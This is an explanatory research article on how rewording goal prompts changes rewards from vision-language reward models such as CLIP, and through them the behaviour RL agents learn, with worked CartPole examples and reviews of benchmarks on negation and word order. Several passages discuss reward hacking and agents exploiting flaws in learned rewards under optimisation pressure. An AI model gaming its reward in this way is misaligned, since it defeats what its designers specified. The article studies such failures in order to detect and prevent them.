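# How the wording of a goal affects vision-language reward models and the behaviour they teach

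## How a sentence becomes a reward

A vision-language reward model scores how well an image or video matches a sentence, and a robot or simulated agent learns using that score as its reward. The sentence, or goal prompt, can be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Researchers took up the idea because the older ways of defining success take much more work than writing a sentence. Either an engineer writes a formula for it, which is hard for kneeling or for folding a napkin without tearing it, or people watch and rate many attempts. But many sentences can describe the same goal, and the choice among them may change the reward and, through it, the behaviour.

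### Reinforcement learning and CartPole

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a number. At each step the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, usually with later rewards counting a little less:

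g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor, at or slightly below 1. Training changes the policy to increase its expected return, and the reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designer wanted. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the designer therefore has to specify the reward so that the policy with the highest expected return is also the one that does the job.

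CartPole is the field's standard small example. In the version that Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents, a hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has two actions: push the cart left or push it right. Four numbers make up the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each starts at a random value between -0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins almost upright. The agent earns 1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is thus the number of steps survived. (The reward is the same on every step, so a fall costs the agent something only through early termination, a detail that matters a good deal once a sentence supplies the reward.)

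CartPole is a useful test for vision-language reward models because researchers can compare a model's rewards with the ground-truth reward, and because success depends mostly on a single quantity, the pole's angle.

### CLIP and the cosine reward

Replacing the "+1 per step" reward with a sentence requires a function that takes an image and a text and returns a number. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, provides one. It has two neural networks, a text encoder and an image encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. Both embeddings have the same length, so a program can compare them directly.

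OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, the task was to predict which of 32,768 text snippets accompanied a given image. Training pushes matching images and texts towards the same direction in the shared space and pushes mismatched ones apart. Afterwards, a photograph of a dog lies closer to "a photo of a dog" than to "a photo of a cat", and the same holds for a wide range of things that nobody labelled by hand.

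This objective brings the vectors of two captions close together only to the extent that the captions tend to accompany similar pictures. It doesn't directly require captions with the same meaning to share a vector. When OpenAI released CLIP, it warned that classifiers built on the model can be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes need trial and error with the prompt.

The reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

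R(s) = (t · v(s)) / (‖t‖ ‖v(s)‖)

Here t is the embedding of the goal prompt and v(s) is the embedding of the frame the simulator renders from state s. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies between -1 and 1 and depends only on their directions, not their lengths.

Rewording a prompt can change which frame earns the higher reward, as an invented two-dimensional example shows. The prompt is at (0.6, 0.8), a frame with an upright pole is at (0.8, 0.6), and a frame with a leaning pole is at (1, 0). The rewards are 0.96 for the upright pole and 0.60 for the leaning one. A paraphrase at (0.8, 0.6) raises the rewards to 1.00 and 0.80, which narrows the gap but still favours the upright pole. A paraphrase at (0.96, 0.28) gives 0.94 and 0.96, so the leaning pole scores higher. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

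Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) introduced the zero-shot version of this method, which uses CLIP without further training, in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Most earlier attempts had needed to fine-tune CLIP or a similar model on data from the task. Rocamonde and colleagues named their method VLM-RM, and one round of it on CartPole goes as follows.

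The text encoder embeds the goal prompt once, before training starts. The agent then pushes the cart, the simulator computes the new state, and the program stores the step without a reward. After enough steps have accumulated, the program runs their rendered frames through the image encoder and computes the cosine similarity between each frame's embedding and the prompt embedding, which becomes the reward for that step. The labelled steps go into a replay buffer, from which the learning algorithm samples to update the agent. For CartPole, the algorithm was Deep Q-Network (DQN), which trains a small network to estimate the return that will follow each of the two pushes, and the policy picks the push with the higher estimate. Rocamonde and colleagues ran this cycle for 3 million steps in 200-step episodes, with 200 updates after every 200 steps.

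The sentence enters the process at only one point, as a fixed vector. Rewording the sentence changes that vector, and therefore every CLIP reward the agent receives, but leaves the simulator, the frames and the algorithm unchanged. This makes CLIP rewards convenient for experiments on wording.

With the prompt "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", the CartPole agents reached a 100% success rate under most settings of goal-baseline regularisation, an optional correction that uses a second, neutral prompt. Rocamonde and colleagues had replaced early termination with a penalty for dropping the pole, which does not depend on the prompt. They also trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, and it reached a 100% success rate on five, including kneeling and the splits. It failed completely at standing on one leg and standing with crossed arms, and further work on the prompts brought no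 major improvement.

They report that they did no prompt engineering: "these are the first prompts we tried for every task". This means the results did not come from a long search for a lucky phrase, and it suggests that workable phrases are not rare. But testing one sentence per task cannot show how similar sentences would have performed. The paper's claim that the method is robust is about large CLIP models compared with small ones, not about different wordings. In a companion article, *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) describe the set-up as a toy model of using pretrained models to oversee other models, and name its behaviour under optimisation pressure as the first major open question. An agent that trains for millions of steps has many chances to find whatever a particular sentence happens to reward.

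Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) varied this formula in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. They compared each frame with the goal prompt and with a set of other goals, then turned the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1. The reward was 1 if the goal's probability passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. A change in wording that shifts the probability slightly therefore has no effect on the reward unless the probability crosses the threshold, in which case the reward switches between 0 and 1. The reward also depends on the wording of the other goals.

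CLIP rewards remain in use, partly because they are fast. *MARVL* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, still lists the cosine score as a common choice. In a small comparison in *Reward-Zero* (2026), CLIP scored a frame in about 5 milliseconds, while a model that first wrote a caption needed about 2 seconds. This 400-fold difference determines whether it is practical to compute a reward at every step. CLIP recognised forward progress in 13 of 18 cases and the best captioning set-up in 12, too small a difference to show that either is more accurate.

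### Models that answer in words

Robotics researchers have shifted their attention to generative vision-language models, which take in images and text together and produce text. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes the move from similarity scores to large models trained on robot recordings. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, call the zero-shot use of general-purpose models "increasingly popular". They define a reward model as a function from a sequence of observations and an instruction to a sequence of rewards, which covers all of these approaches.

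One way to get a reward from a vision-language model is to ask it for a score. Lee and colleagues show the model a video and a task description and ask for a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal has changed and 5 means that the final state meets every requirement. They tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes with human-verified labels. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the purpose, was off by 0.67 points on average, and the worst by 1.61. Using their model's scores as the reward for a real robot arm raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80% over 20 trials, compared with 90% when a person gave the reward.

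The other way is to ask the model whether a statement is true and use its confidence as the reward. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) give the model a video and the statement that it shows a robot completing a certain task, then take the log probability of the answer "True" as the reward. They chose this method because open models handle numbers badly. When one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had to write progress figures for shuffled frames, the rank correlation between its figures and the frames' true order was 0.32 on successful episodes. Using the probability of "True" from the same model raised the correlation to 0.94.

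Wording can affect the reward in more ways here than with CLIP. The goal prompt sits inside a longer template of instructions, and the network processes goal, template and video together, so a reworded goal can alter how the model processes the video. Chen and colleagues found that their reward also depends on the template's formatting and the choice of answer word. Even mentioning a goal can bias the result. *D&A* (2026) reports that existing methods often hallucinate progress in failed attempts because they implicitly assume success, and it addresses this by having the model write an explicit definition of success before scoring.

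### Equal rewards for paraphrases, different rewards for opposites

In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) define paraphrase invariance, which means that the same behaviour should get the same reward under descriptions with the same meaning. A reward model should also be sensitive to meaning, so that the reward changes when the prompt is changed to describe something else.

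A reward model can be consistent across paraphrases without responding to what the prompt means. Suppose a reward model for CartPole measures the pole's angle in the image and ignores the text. It gives identical rewards under "pole vertically upright on top of the cart", "the pole stands straight up" and "the pole has fallen over", so an agent would learn to balance the pole under all three prompts, although the last one describes failure. A researcher who tested only paraphrases would report that the model is robust to wording, which is why a prompt with the opposite meaning is a useful control. A model can also respond to meaning but be inconsistent across paraphrases. For example, it may separate upright from fallen poles under one phrasing but score the same upright pole far lower under another.

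Chen and colleagues raise the same worry about progress scores. On videos of successful attempts, a score that just rises with time will track progress very well under any instruction. To test for this, they paired 150 successful episodes first with the right instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. With the wrong instructions, the mean reward fell from -1.68 to -5.04, which on a logarithmic scale is a drop in probability by a factor of about 29. Their reward clearly depends on the text, although an instruction from another task is easy to reject.

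Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, set a harder test. They took 3,584 recordings of a simulated robot whose task was to open the middle drawer, and rescored them with Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data, changing only the instruction. The scores are Robometer's estimates of the probability of success:

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the top drawer instead |
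|---|---|---|
| open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer's scores depend on whether the instruction involves opening a drawer, since every score falls to almost zero with the cup instruction, but they barely depend on which drawer it names. With "open the top drawer", recordings of the robot opening the middle drawer still score higher than recordings of it opening the top one. Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model made the same mistake, giving the wrong drawer 4.91 and the right one 4.83 on its five-point scale, even though they had trained it on videos paired with deliberately wrong commands to make it use the text. That training does help in general. In a smaller version of the model, it cut the average error on their benchmark from 1.45 to 1.08.

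An opposite prompt should reverse the ranking of frames, not just change their scores. Under "the pole has fallen over", a fallen pole should score higher than an upright one. If the model instead lowered every frame's reward by the same amount, the scores would change with the prompt, but in episodes of fixed length the agent would still learn to balance the pole.

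## When a change of wording can change the learned behaviour

Rewording a prompt nearly always changes a CLIP reward. Some of these changes do not affect the best policy, but others reverse it even though the reward values barely change. Simple algebra can show which case applies before an agent is trained.

### How far apart two prompts can push the reward

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the embeddings, so we can scale both to length 1. Write g for the prompt's unit vector and s for the frame's. The reward is then a plain dot product, R(s) = g·s, and two prompts give the same frame rewards that differ by

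R₁(s) − R₂(s) = (g₁ − g₂)·s ≤ ‖g₁ − g₂‖

The inequality holds because the dot product of a vector with a unit vector cannot exceed the vector's own length. That length follows from the similarity of the two texts:

‖g₁ − g₂‖ = √(2 − 2 g₁·g₂)

Two prompts with a text similarity of 0.95 are √0.1 ≈ 0.32 apart, so the reward for any frame can differ by at most 0.32 between them.

The bound guarantees very little if the rewards for one prompt vary by only a few hundredths across all the states the agent can reach. If an upright pole scores 0.04 more than a fallen one, the bound allows a change eight times as large as that difference. The bound alone rules out a reversal only if the prompts are less than 0.02 apart, because otherwise one frame's reward could fall by 0.02 while the other's rose by 0.02. That requires a text similarity above 0.9998, so the prompts would have to be nearly the same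 sentence.

The bound can be much tighter because the frames also resemble each other. Changing the prompt changes the reward gap between two frames s and s′ by (g₁ − g₂)·(s − s′), which is at most ‖g₁ − g₂‖ ‖s − s′‖. CartPole frames share a background, a track and a cart, so suppose that an upright and a fallen frame have a similarity of 0.99, which puts them 0.14 apart. If the prompts are 0.32 apart, the gap can change by at most 0.32 × 0.14 ≈ 0.045, which is still just enough to reverse a gap of 0.04. With the same assumed frame similarity and reward gap, a reversal is impossible if the text similarity exceeds 0.96.

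Both bounds describe the worst case, in which the difference between the prompts points along the line from one frame to the other. In a space of 512 dimensions, a direction picked at random has a component of only about 0.04 along any given line, so a random change to the prompt would typically alter the gap by about 0.002. But rewording isn't random, and replacing "upright" with "fallen" changes the part of the sentence that should line up with the difference between the frames, so a good encoder should produce a large effect. The bounds depend only on distance, so they apply equally to a paraphrase and to an opposite prompt with the same text similarity. A similarity of 0.95 is therefore not enough to establish whether the new prompt will teach the same behaviour.

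The problem remains under goal-baseline regularisation, an optional correction that Rocamonde and colleagues apply. The correction projects each frame's embedding s towards the line through the goal prompt g and a neutral prompt b. At full strength, if no frame lies beyond the goal on that line, it ranks frames by g·s − b·s, which measures how much better a frame matches "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" than "pole and cart". Rewording the goal changes this quantity by (g₁ − g₂)·s, the same amount as without the correction, and the wording of the neutral prompt now matters too. The correction helps only to the extent that it widens the gap between good and bad frames.

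### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Suppose that a paraphrase multiplies every reward by a positive number a and adds a constant c. In an episode of T steps, the new return is

a·G + c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

where G is the old return. If every episode lasts T steps, the added term is the same whatever the agent does. Multiplying by a stretches the differences between policies without reordering them. The best policy under the old prompt is still the best under the new one.

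Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, state the same result for discounted tasks that never end. They also include another harmless change, potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over an episode these terms cancel, leaving almost only the contribution of the starting state, which the agent cannot control.

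The size of a change in reward is a poor guide to the change in behaviour. Three prompts with invented scores illustrate this. Prompt A gives an upright pole 0.30 and a fallen one 0.26. A paraphrase gives them 0.22 and 0.20, and an opposite prompt gives them 0.27 and 0.28. The paraphrase's scores differ from prompt A's by 0.06 to 0.08, but they teach the same behaviour in episodes of fixed length because the upright pole still scores higher. The opposite prompt's scores differ from prompt A's by at most 0.03, but that is enough to make the fallen pole score higher.

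Correlation is a better measure because it also ignores shifts and positive scaling. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance first removes any potential shaping and then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in harmless ways and 1 for exact opposites. Rocamonde and colleagues show that when the reward depends only on the state reached, the distance reduces to a plain correlation between the two rewards. They used it to compare CLIP with ground-truth rewards and human labels, but it works equally well for comparing two prompts and doesn't require training an agent.

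A change in the environment can also reveal differences between rewards that did not affect behaviour during training. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent trained on either reward goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's least preferred state. Similarly, two goal wordings that train identical CartPole agents may produce different rankings of the states that neither agent visits.

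A small EPIC distance guarantees a limit on lost return, but the limit is loose. If an agent follows the best policy for reward B when reward A is the one that matters, it loses at most 16K‖R_A‖D/(1 − γ) in return. Here D is the distance, ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the rewards, and K grows when the chosen transitions under-represent the ones the trained agents will meet. At γ = 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600. *STARC* (2023) objects that the bound should measure the loss relative to the total reward the agent could have gained. The objection has some force for CLIP, where success and failure may differ by only a few hundredths per step.

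Two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how quickly an agent learns from them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. This happens when the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce all get nearly the same reward, which makes the gradient almost zero. The minimum training time for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those rewards, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum tenfold.

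A paraphrase that halves every reward cuts the variance to a quarter, which raises the minimum training time by a factor of about 1.6. Normalising the rewards, which is common practice, reverses this. Normalising helps less when the wording separates upright from fallen poles but scores every kind of fall alike, because nearly all attempts early in training are falls. Razin and colleagues proved their results for language models trained by policy gradient, with exact gradients, and checked them on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The results suggest a plausible mechanism for CartPole but don't predict what will happen there.

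A constant offset can also slow learning. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.27 on every step adds 27 to the value of every state, and the network has to learn that number accurately before a difference of 0.04 in one step's reward shows up. Subtracting the average reward often helps for this reason.

### When episodes can end early

The argument about constants assumed that every episode has the same length. Standard CartPole breaks this assumption, because a fall ends the episode. Take prompt A and the opposite prompt from the invented example, and compare an agent that balances for 200 steps with one that drops the pole after 10. With no discounting, their returns are:

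| Prompt and type of episode | Balances for 200 steps | Drops the pole after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, always 200 steps | 60.0 | 52.4 |
| Opposite prompt, always 200 steps | 54.0 | 55.9 |
| Prompt A, a fall ends the episode | 60.0 | 3.0 |
| Opposite prompt, a fall ends the episode | 54.0 | 2.7 |

In episodes of fixed length, the opposite prompt teaches the agent to drop the pole, as it should. With early termination, it teaches the agent to balance the pole, because 200 steps at a reward of 0.27 add up to far more than the agent can collect in ten steps. A fallen pole scores higher, at 0.28, but the episode ends before the agent can earn that reward.

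Subtracting 0.31 from every reward under prompt A leaves the prompt correct and the ranking of frames intact, but an upright pole now earns −0.01 per step. If the episode ends when the pole falls, balancing for 200 steps returns −2.0 and falling after ten returns −0.1, so the agent learns to fall as fast as it can. In episodes of fixed length, the subtraction would not change the learned behaviour.

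Ending an episode amounts to giving the agent a reward of zero on every step that would have followed, so adding a constant to the reward for each step played changes how much the agent gains by keeping the episode going. This is why Rocamonde and colleagues replaced early termination with a penalty for dropping the pole, noting that otherwise "any positive reward function will lead to the agent solving the CartPole task". But the penalty can also outweigh the effect of the prompt. In the invented example, the opposite prompt favours dropping the pole by only 1.9 over the whole episode, so any penalty totalling more than 1.9 would make the agent balance the pole under that prompt as well.

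Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns from expert demonstrations, had already encountered this problem. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied methods that train a network called a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and reward the agent when its behaviour is classified as the expert's. In one run they left the discriminator untrained, so that it output 0.5 for everything and the reward was −log(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.69 on every step. Although this reward contained no information about hopping, the agent still reached a return of around 1,000 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. That was about a third of the expert's return and more than that of an agent that had copied the demonstrations directly. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that when a reward is always positive, it is hard to attribute the agent's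 success to what the reward model has learned. They propose also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero.

Rewards that are always negative have the reverse effect and push agents to finish early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests for both with a three-state environment in which every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a survival bias does well in the +1 version and badly in the −1 version, so a researcher who ran only the +1 version would miss the bias.

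A vision-language reward model can favour longer or shorter episodes, depending on how it produces its score. CLIP usually gives a caption and a related image a small positive cosine similarity, so when episodes can end early, the agent collects more reward by surviving. The log probability that Chen and colleagues use as a reward is never above zero, so if a designer used it unmodified in a task that ends on failure, failing quickly could be the best policy even with a good prompt.

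Early termination makes paraphrases look more interchangeable than they are. If ten CartPole agents trained on ten paraphrases all learn to balance the pole, the cause may be that all ten rewards were positive, since any positive reward encourages an agent to keep the episode going. Training another agent on a prompt with the opposite meaning would expose this problem.

### Preserving the order of trajectories

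Matching rewards exactly, or even up to shift and scale, is a lot to ask of a sentence. Rahman and Wachs (2026), in *Inference-Based Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker requirement as part of a framework they call InfeRL. A trajectory τ is the record of one episode, R(τ) is its true return, and R̂(τ) is the return inferred by the vision-language model. Their condition, order preservation or monotonicity, is that for any two trajectories

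R̂(τ₁) ≤ R̂(τ₂) implies R(τ₁) ≤ R(τ₂)

The inferred return must always be higher for a better trajectory than for a worse one, but its scale and the size of the gaps don't matter. This condition is attractive because researchers can check it on recorded episodes, for instance with Kendall's τ, and compare prompts before training.

When episodes can end early, the inferred returns can rank them in almost the same order whatever the prompt says. If the reward at every step is between 0.27 and 0.28, an episode of n steps has an inferred return between 0.27n and 0.28n, so an episode at least 4% longer than another always has the higher inferred return. In CartPole, the true return is the episode's length. This would explain why Rahman and Wachs found almost perfect rankings even with a prompt describing a fallen pole, if their recorded episodes could end early.

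They use order preservation to derive a lemma that any policy update that increases the expected inferred return also increases the expected true return. In their proof sketch, they argue that policy-gradient methods make trajectories with a high inferred return more likely, and that these trajectories also have a high true return because of order preservation.

The lemma is false as stated. Suppose an agent can produce three outcomes:

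| Outcome | True return | Inferred return |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 1 | 9 |
| Good | 10 | 10 |

The inferred returns rank the outcomes in the same order as the true returns. An agent that gets the bad outcome half the time and the good one half the time has an expected return of 5 on both measures. If it switches to the middling outcome every time, its expected inferred return rises from 5 to 9, but its expected true return falls from 5 to 1. This can happen because keeping the order preserves only the ranking of single trajectories, while expected return also depends on the size of the gaps between their returns.

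The true return can also fall when training takes small policy-gradient steps instead of making this jump at once. Suppose the agent produces the bad, middling and good outcomes with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and its softmax policy over these outcomes takes one exact policy-gradient step on the inferred return, with a step size of 0.1. The probabilities become 8.8%, 81.5% and 9.7%. The expected inferred return rises from 8.20 to 8.31, while the expected true return falls from 1.80 to 1.79. Because the middling outcome scores above the agent's average and is already common, the update raises its probability, partly at the expense of the good outcome.

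If training continued, this agent would eventually settle on the good outcome, which is the best under both returns. The idea still holds when an agent can reliably produce the trajectory with the highest inferred return, because order preservation ensures that no trajectory has a higher true return. If the lemma allows the expected true return to stay equal, it also holds for updates that do not reduce the probability of the inferred return exceeding any given threshold. It fails when the agent has to choose between a safe, mediocre result and a risky, good one.

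Paraphrases can disagree about exactly this kind of trade. Here are two wordings, again with invented scores and episodes fixed at 200 steps:

| Wording | Upright | Leaning | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Second paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Both wordings rank an upright pole above a leaning one, and a leaning pole above a fallen one. Suppose a cautious policy keeps the pole leaning throughout, while a bold one holds it upright in 70% of episodes and drops it at the start of the rest. The bold policy's expected return is 57.6 under both wordings. The cautious policy returns 54.0 under the first paraphrase and 58.0 under the second, so the bold policy scores higher under the first and the cautious policy under the second. A trained CartPole agent can usually hold the pole upright every time, so it does not have to choose between a safe lean and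 a riskier attempt to hold the pole upright. A robot hand that often drops what it grips may face a similar choice on every attempt.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how strong the lemma's conclusion is. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. The example leading up to their main theorem has the same structure as the counterexample above. An agent in a middle state either stays there or moves to one of the two extremes with equal probability, and the two rewards rank these options differently. They then prove that, over the set of all stationary policies (fixed rules that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same is true when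 only near-optimal policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, there are always unhackable pairs that match less closely.

The definition of hackability is symmetric, so it applies to two paraphrases as well as to a proxy and a true reward. Unless both wordings rank all policies identically, or one gives them all the same value, some policy change raises the expected reward under one wording and lowers it under the other. But training may never come near such a change. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive". The theorem behind this result also covers only environments with finitely many states, and CartPole has infinitely many.

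### Rewards that depend on several frames

The learning algorithm may affect how much damage an imperfect reward does. Rahman and Wachs expect that scoring a short clip instead of a single frame will harm DQN more than PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method). DQN estimates the value of an action from the reward on that step plus the estimated value of the next state. This works if the reward depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). With a four-frame clip, the same action in the same state can get different rewards depending on the three previous frames, so DQN learns from inconsistent targets and passes the errors back to earlier states. Policy-gradient methods can use the return of the whole episode, so they don't need each step's reward to be Markov.

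The argument is sound for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which uses only complete returns. It is weaker for PPO, because standard implementations also use estimated state values to evaluate actions. Rahman and Wachs describe a straightforward remedy for the non-Markov reward, which is to include in the agent's state the same frames that the model scores. The problem does not arise for CLIP rewards computed from one frame at a time, as in Rocamonde and colleagues' CartPole runs with DQN, where any effect of wording must come from the scores themselves.

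## What CLIP-like encoders do with paraphrases, negations and opposites

Researchers have studied how CLIP-like encoders handle rewording when no agent is involved. They mostly gave the encoders images and captions and checked which pairs had the highest cosine similarity. They used photographs, videos and generated scenes rather than CartPole frames, so we can only infer how their results apply to prompts about the pole.

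### What training on captions teaches

During training, CLIP has to pick out each image's caption from thousands of others, which usually describe different things. It can match a photograph of a horse eating grass using little more than the words "horse" and "grass", because the batch is unlikely to include a caption about grass eating a horse. An encoder that ignored word order would therefore do almost as well at this task.

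In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search datasets and measured how often the models still found the right image. Most models lost only a little accuracy. CLIP's training is essentially the same search task, so they argue that an encoder can do well in training without learning much about word order or relations. Adding captions with swapped words to the training data as wrong answers made the models better at both, which supports this explanation.

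Negation is also a problem because people write captions about what a picture shows and rarely about what is missing from it. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes CLIP's trouble with negation largely to the shortage of captions that mention what is missing.

CLIP's text encoder represents the relation internally, but much of that information is missing from its output. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, built captions of up to five short statements and changed one relation in each, for example from "on" to "beneath". A simple classifier could identify the new relation almost perfectly from CLIP's internal vectors for the changed word. When it used the single vector that summarises the caption, its accuracy was only 7 percentage points above chance, compared with 37 points for a classifier that counted words. For colours,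 the two were nearly equal, at 31 and 33 points. A CLIP reward uses only the summary vector, but the loss should be smaller for a short pole prompt. With one-sentence captions, the summary-vector classifier's margin above chance for relations was about half that of the word-counting classifier, instead of a fifth.

### Word order, relations and poses

*Winoground* (2022) was an early test of whether models can distinguish captions that use the same words in a different order. Each item has two such captions and an image to match each one. To pass, a model must score both correct pairs above both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one item in six. On a small subset where both images come from the same series, people passed 91% of items and CLIP passed none.

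Yuksekgonul and colleagues followed with a much larger benchmark of over 50,000 cases. Some cases tested spatial relations by pairing a picture with two captions, such as "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". CLIP scored the right caption higher in 56% of these cases, where guessing gives 50%. Another task was to pick the original caption from five options, the other four being scrambled versions of it, so guessing gives 20%. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that a large version of CLIP reached 46% on this task and that SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same type, reached 28%.

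The newest test is also the closest to CartPole, because its paired images show the same scene with one thing changed. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, generated 1,776 such pairs, which differ in 8% of their pixels on average, compared with about 97% in *Winoground*. They applied the same pass rule to 22 encoders. The best passed 13.9% of items and the smallest original CLIP model 4.4%, both below the 16.7% expected from random scores. Results for 14 of the encoders varied greatly with the kind of change:

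| What changed in the image and caption | Items passed, lowest to highest encoder |
|---|---|
| An object's colour | 20–52% |
| A pose | 4–14% |
| A state, such as a full or empty cup | 0.2–3.2% |
| An object's position | 0–0.7% |

An upright pole and a fallen one differ in something like pose or state, so these results are discouraging for pole prompts. The average pass rate for poses fell from 10.4% with short captions to 5.3% with long ones, which is a reason to keep goal prompts short.

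However, the pass rule demands more than a reward does. Suppose an encoder gives these invented scores:

| Prompt | Upright frame | Fallen frame |
|---|---|---|
| "the pole is upright" | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| "the pole has fallen" | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The encoder fails the item because "the pole has fallen" scores higher than "the pole is upright" with every frame, including the upright one. Each prompt still ranks the two frames correctly, and would teach the right behaviour in episodes of fixed length. Real encoders have similar biases. On an older benchmark of object positions, Delisle and Perona found that the smallest CLIP model gave the correct word of "on" and "under" the higher score for 92% of the pictures where "on" was right, but for only 22% of those where "under" was right. Such a fixed bias makes an encoder fail more often than random scores would, but it adds the same amount to every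 frame's reward.

A preference for one of the images does more harm. If the upright frame scores higher with almost any sentence about poles, it will rank first under both the goal prompt and the opposite prompt. One part of *CompoSET* tests for this by requiring each of two captions to score higher with its own image. Random scores would pass 25% of the time, and the best encoder passed 29.6%. If CartPole frames were as hard as these scenes, an opposite prompt would often fail to reverse the ranking. Goal-baseline regularisation might help, since subtracting the neutral prompt's score removes any preference for a frame that the goal and neutral prompts share.

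The same encoders score much higher under a more lenient rule. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) compares the total score of the two correct image-caption pairs with the total of the two incorrect ones, which cancels preferences for a caption or an image. A SigLIP model matched 67% of *Winoground* items correctly by this rule, where guessing gives 50%, but passed 10% by the usual rule. The encoder therefore holds some information about word order that the standard test doesn't detect. However, a reward computed from one prompt can't cancel a preference for an image in this way.

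The averages also hide large differences between scenes. In *CompoSET*, the scene accounted for 53% of the variation in how far the right caption outscored the alternatives, and the choice of encoder for only 10%. The scenes contain about 21 objects each, whereas a CartPole frame shows a cart, a pole and a track. An encoder can do badly on the benchmark and still rank the frames of one simple environment correctly. Testing this requires scoring frames from that environment.

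### "Upright" and "not fallen"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons to avoid describing a goal by what is absent, as in "the pole has not fallen". In many of its benchmark's 79,000 examples, an encoder's scores select one of four descriptions of an image. On one set of photographs, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what the image included and 3% of the time when it stated what was absent.

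CLIP did worse than guessing because the wrong answers often named something in the picture. For a photograph of a dog, the false statement "this image does not include a dog" scores highly because it contains the word "dog", while the true statement "this image does not include a cat" names nothing in the photograph. Larger models and newer encoders did no better.

The 3% figure overstates the problem for rewards, because it comes from choosing the best caption for an image, whereas a reward compares images against one caption. When Alhamoud and colleagues used captions to search for images, adding a negation to the captions reduced the share of searches with the right image in the top five only from 54.8% to 48.0%. But that test is easier than scoring a goal such as "not fallen", because the rest of each caption still described the image, and "not fallen" contains no other description.

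*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved a text embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly similar direction for different concepts. That direction alone ranked images without the concept above images with it in about 70% of comparisons, so the encoder does register the negation. But the embedding of "not fallen" is the embedding of "fallen" plus this smaller shift, so the reward for a frame still includes its similarity to "fallen", added to its similarity to the shift.

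A shift of this size corresponds to a text similarity of about 0.95, the case worked through in the previous section. With the frame similarity assumed there, adding "not" can change the reward gap between an upright and a fallen frame by at most a little over 0.04. If "fallen" favours the fallen frame by 0.04, adding "not" reverses the ranking only if it shifts the text embedding almost exactly along the difference between the frame embeddings. A prompt with "not fallen" may therefore reward a fallen pole, while "upright" avoids the problem. The signal also varied with the form of negation. It was strongest for "not a" and weakest for "no", with "without a" and "lacking a" in between.

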